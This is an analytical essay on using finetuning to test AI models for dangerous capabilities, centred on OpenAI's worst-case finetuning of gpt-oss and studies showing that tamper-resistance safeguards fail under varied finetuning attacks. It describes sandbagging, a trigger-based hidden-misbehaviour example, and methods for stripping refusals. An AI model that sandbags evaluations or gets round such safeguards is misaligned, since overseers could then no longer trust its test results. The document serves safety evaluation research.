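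The comparison holds only for a fixed period because finetuning methods improve. A developer that keeps the weights private can repeat the evaluation every few months and restrict the model if the result gets worse. Once it releases the weights, it can still repeat the evaluation but can't take the model back. Its red team would have to stand in for everyone who might work on the model in later years, and Redwood doubts that any developer could assemble a team that represents the whole machine-learning research community. The margin for an open-weight model therefore has to include a forecast of future methods.

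For the question about the model's own behaviour, finetuning gives a useful bound if three conditions hold. The model must underperform on the training tasks whenever it would underperform on the test tasks, underperforming must lower its reward or raise its loss, and training must succeed in removing the underperformance.

Finetuning can fail to correct sandbagging for mundane reasons. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50 per cent chance that this task is in the test set, so the model is never finetuned on it. Underperformance may also go unpunished if graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the model's best. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries, so a model that avoids its best strategy during training may never be rewarded for it. Redwood suggests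 that humans could often fix this last problem by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does.

If finetuning reliably gets within a few points of a model's true performance, a developer can cover the gap with a safety margin. However, even a few points may be too many when the threshold concerns rare behaviour, since a model that sandbags on one task in a thousand loses hardly any reward for it.

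### The worst-case finetuning of gpt-oss

Developers were slow to include finetuning in tests for dangerous capabilities. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argued that companies were underestimating risks because they did not train and test versions specialised for dangerous tasks. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through. A commenter recalled that when their team began this kind of testing in 2022, everyone agreed that finetuning would eventually become part of it, but it was still not the norm almost three years later.

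In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model with 117 billion weights that anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible by finetuning it before the release. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

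Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make two specialised versions of the model, and trained both to stop refusing harmful requests. They trained one to answer biology questions while searching the web and to find deliberate errors in laboratory protocols. They trained the other on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions. They used a separate set of puzzles to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test, so they did not use test scores to select the model.

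The standard for success was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged an earlier model, o3, to be below High in both fields, so o3 served as a reference point. The biology tests also had human expert scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives most of the comparisons in the table.

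| Biology test | Expert score | Finetuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

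The first row shows how much the protocol can matter. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, but after finetuning it scored higher than the experts. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have learned nothing about what the model knew.

The finetuned model scored a point higher than o3 on one of the four tests and lower on the other three. On a further set of tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

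Finetuning made little difference to hacking performance. The score on the professional puzzles rose by less than the measurement uncertainty and ended 3 points below o3's. No model completed any of the five exercises in simulated computer networks without help. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than 4 points. This estimate of the elicitation gap is newer than METR's 8 points for GPT-4, and it is consistent with the idea that a well-trained model has little left to gain from modest extra effort.

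That idea doesn't hold equally in every field. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search. On the hacking tasks, the original model never refused, and web search helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits and giving up on promising approaches. A safety margin estimated from the hacking results would have been much too small for the biology test that the released model refused to answer.

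The number of attempts also affects the result. Wallace and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if the model solved it at least once in 12 tries. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. They note that so many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for weaknesses, but would probably put off an attacker who had to avoid detection on a live system.

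OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the finetuned model did not reach the High level in either field, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their results could still be too low because the training sets were small and left out important skills, the software around the model was simple, and they did no additional pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. The main text of their paper doesn't give the learning rates they searched or the number of seeds, so readers can't judge how close the training came to a plateau.

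### What the outside reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined three that the reviewers had marked as urgent:

- Use best-of-N scaffolding, which picks the best of several attempts, in all the evaluations. OpenAI had tried it in some and expected little further gain.
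- Stop using ProtocolQA to set thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information.
- Estimate how well closed models would do if open models answered the questions they refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions anyway.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and later judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent ones. These included training on data more like ProtocolQA and separating refusals from real failures. ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so whether a model was judged to be at the High level could depend on it. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models.

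METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published which scores would put a model at the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Under OpenAI's framework, the final decision is a holistic judgement that also considers threat models and safeguards. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't check whether the gap between the measured score and the threshold was large enough to allow for possible shortcomings in the finetuning.

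OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### Comparing a release with what is already available

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether gpt-oss would give attackers anything new by comparing it with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these models came close to gpt-oss's score.

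The comparison was uneven because only gpt-oss was finetuned, which made it look more dangerous relative to its rivals. If it was only slightly ahead of them, finetuning all four models in the same way would probably have reduced or reversed its lead. The unequal treatment therefore supports the conclusion that the release added little risk, but it also means that the tests underestimated how dangerous the models already available could become.

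A test of added risk can miss a large increase that builds up over many releases, and better finetuning can't fix this. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the best one before it, and every developer decides that 3 points is too little to matter. After ten releases, the best score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

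Open-weight models have since improved a great deal. In October 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights, seven times as many as gpt-oss-120b. In December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which solved 65.4 per cent of a set of software tasks that Amazon had kept out of its training data. On the same tasks, Muse Spark Open solved 28.1 per cent and GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, solved 55.3 per cent. These scores don't measure skill in biology or hacking, but a developer that compared its next model with the best open one would now have a far higher baseline than OpenAI had in 2025. The gpt-oss results give no assurance about the newer models, each of which would need its own finetuning test.

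### Safeguards that fail under a different protocol

Some developers try to build safeguards into a model's weights, so that it will keep refusing harmful requests even after someone finetunes it to comply. To test such a safeguard, an evaluator finetunes the protected model on harmful examples. Unlike in most finetuning evaluations, the hoped-for result is little change, so an undertuned attack will make a weak safeguard look strong.

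As with elicited performance, the relevant measure of harmfulness is the maximum over all the finetuning protocols an attacker has the resources to run. A test with one fixed protocol gives only a lower bound on this maximum.

Qi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2024 with two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) recounts that changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations. An attacker would have needed only a different version of the same method to get past the safeguards.

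*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) cites a review that found a similar discrepancy across the field. Papers that introduce safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent tests have found that the best safeguards withstand several hundred.

To make such tests harder to pass by accident, Hossain and colleagues used 40 trials to search for the most harmful settings for each combination of model and attack. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added safeguards, against nine kinds of attack. They excluded settings that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search could select models that agreed to everything but could no longer give useful answers.

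The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Taking the maximum of 40 noisy scores inflates the result somewhat. The limit on lost ability is also imprecise, because the knowledge test used only 560 questions. For a model that gets 40 per cent right, a fall of a tenth is 4 percentage points, about twice the standard error of its score. Neither problem seems large enough to explain such high scores for every model.

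Zloczower and colleagues studied the effect of training length. They applied six safeguards to four models and continued the same attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same scale. For one model at the highest learning rate, the harmfulness scores of all six protected versions ended within 0.013 of the unprotected version's score. One safeguard kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the attack also damaged the model's general ability. Most of these safeguards therefore only delayed the attack's effect, and evaluators using a shorter test would have mistaken this for lasting protection.

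Zloczower and colleagues point out that researchers already test attacks on image classifiers by doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack does better. If it does, the original test was too short. The same reasoning applies to tuning a model until its score stops improving.

These results mostly concern whether a model is willing to help, not whether it knows how to do something dangerous, which the biology and hacking tests of gpt-oss tried to measure. One way to limit a model's dangerous knowledge is to filter dangerous material out of its pretraining data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of models trained on DNA and proteins despite such filtering, and that finetuning and probing can recover it. Wallace and colleagues found little sign that filtering had weakened gpt-oss.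 OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology sources, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without this reduction.

### What published evaluations leave out

A government or journalist who doubts a developer's own tests might turn to academic papers instead. *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026 and revised in September, audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It used an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. On this index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9.

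The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best available, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when they ran their tests, so the audit had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, but these papers may also be more careful in other ways.

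Papers often omitted the settings as well. Only 21.2 per cent of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on. Yet an estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. A reader could easily conclude that "AI cannot do this" from a paper that tested an old model with its most useful features switched off.

Small shortfalls can compound. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine choices, such as the model, the tools and the prompt. If each preserves 90 per cent of what the best choice would achieve and the effects multiply, measured performance is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, of the best performance. *Frontier Lag* cautions that real effects are not independent, and that one good choice can make up for a bad one.

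The audit recorded eight settings, including temperature, tools and prompting strategy. Finetuning was not one of them, so the audit doesn't measure how often researchers finetune. It also did not examine developers' tests for dangerous capabilities. Its results are a reason not to treat a low score in an academic paper as an independent check on a developer's safety case, unless the paper tested the same model with comparable effort.

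### Whose finetuning counts

Finetuning can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because training may teach it an ability it did not have. Redwood Research gives the example of testing whether a model can secretly behave badly when its prompt mentions the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this through training, so success would be little evidence of what the model would have done without that training.

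An evaluator can reduce this problem by training and testing on different tasks, though a model that sandbags only on the test tasks may then go undetected. Donoway and colleagues' measure of absorbed information could also help show whether the training taught the ability. But whether the model already had the ability matters less when the concern is what attackers could do, because an attacker who could carry out the same training would end up with a capable model either way.

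That reply works only if the attacker could carry out the same training. Wallace and colleagues point out that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Their result may therefore overstate the danger from novices working alone, the group OpenAI's biology threshold is about.

Another objection is that most users can't finetune a model. This is reasonable for a closed model that people can reach only through a chat window, because prompting and tools are then the main ways to misuse it. A finetuned score becomes relevant to such a model if the provider offers finetuning or someone steals the weights. The objection is much weaker for open-weight models, because one skilled person can finetune a model and share it with everyone else. According to Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*, people can already download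 thousands of open-weight models with the safety training removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Removing refusals is easier than adding expertise, so these numbers don't show that anyone has repeated the more demanding part of OpenAI's experiment.

The attacker's budget also limits which protocols matter. The evaluator wants to measure the elicited performance E(m, t, P), where P is the set of protocols that the feared actor could afford. OpenAI's budget of at least a million dollars is far beyond the means of most individuals but well within those of a government. A developer worried only about individuals could reasonably argue that a test with this budget is too strict.

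For an open-weight release, however, P has to include whatever richer organisations might do and then publish. METR mentions a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively for legitimate research and releases the result, which anyone could then build on for free. OpenAI excluded this case from its threat model and did not ask METR to assess it. A given protocol will also become cheaper as computing does, while the weights stay available. If a model's score is still rising when the evaluator's budget runs out, an attacker with the same budget a few years later could raise it further.
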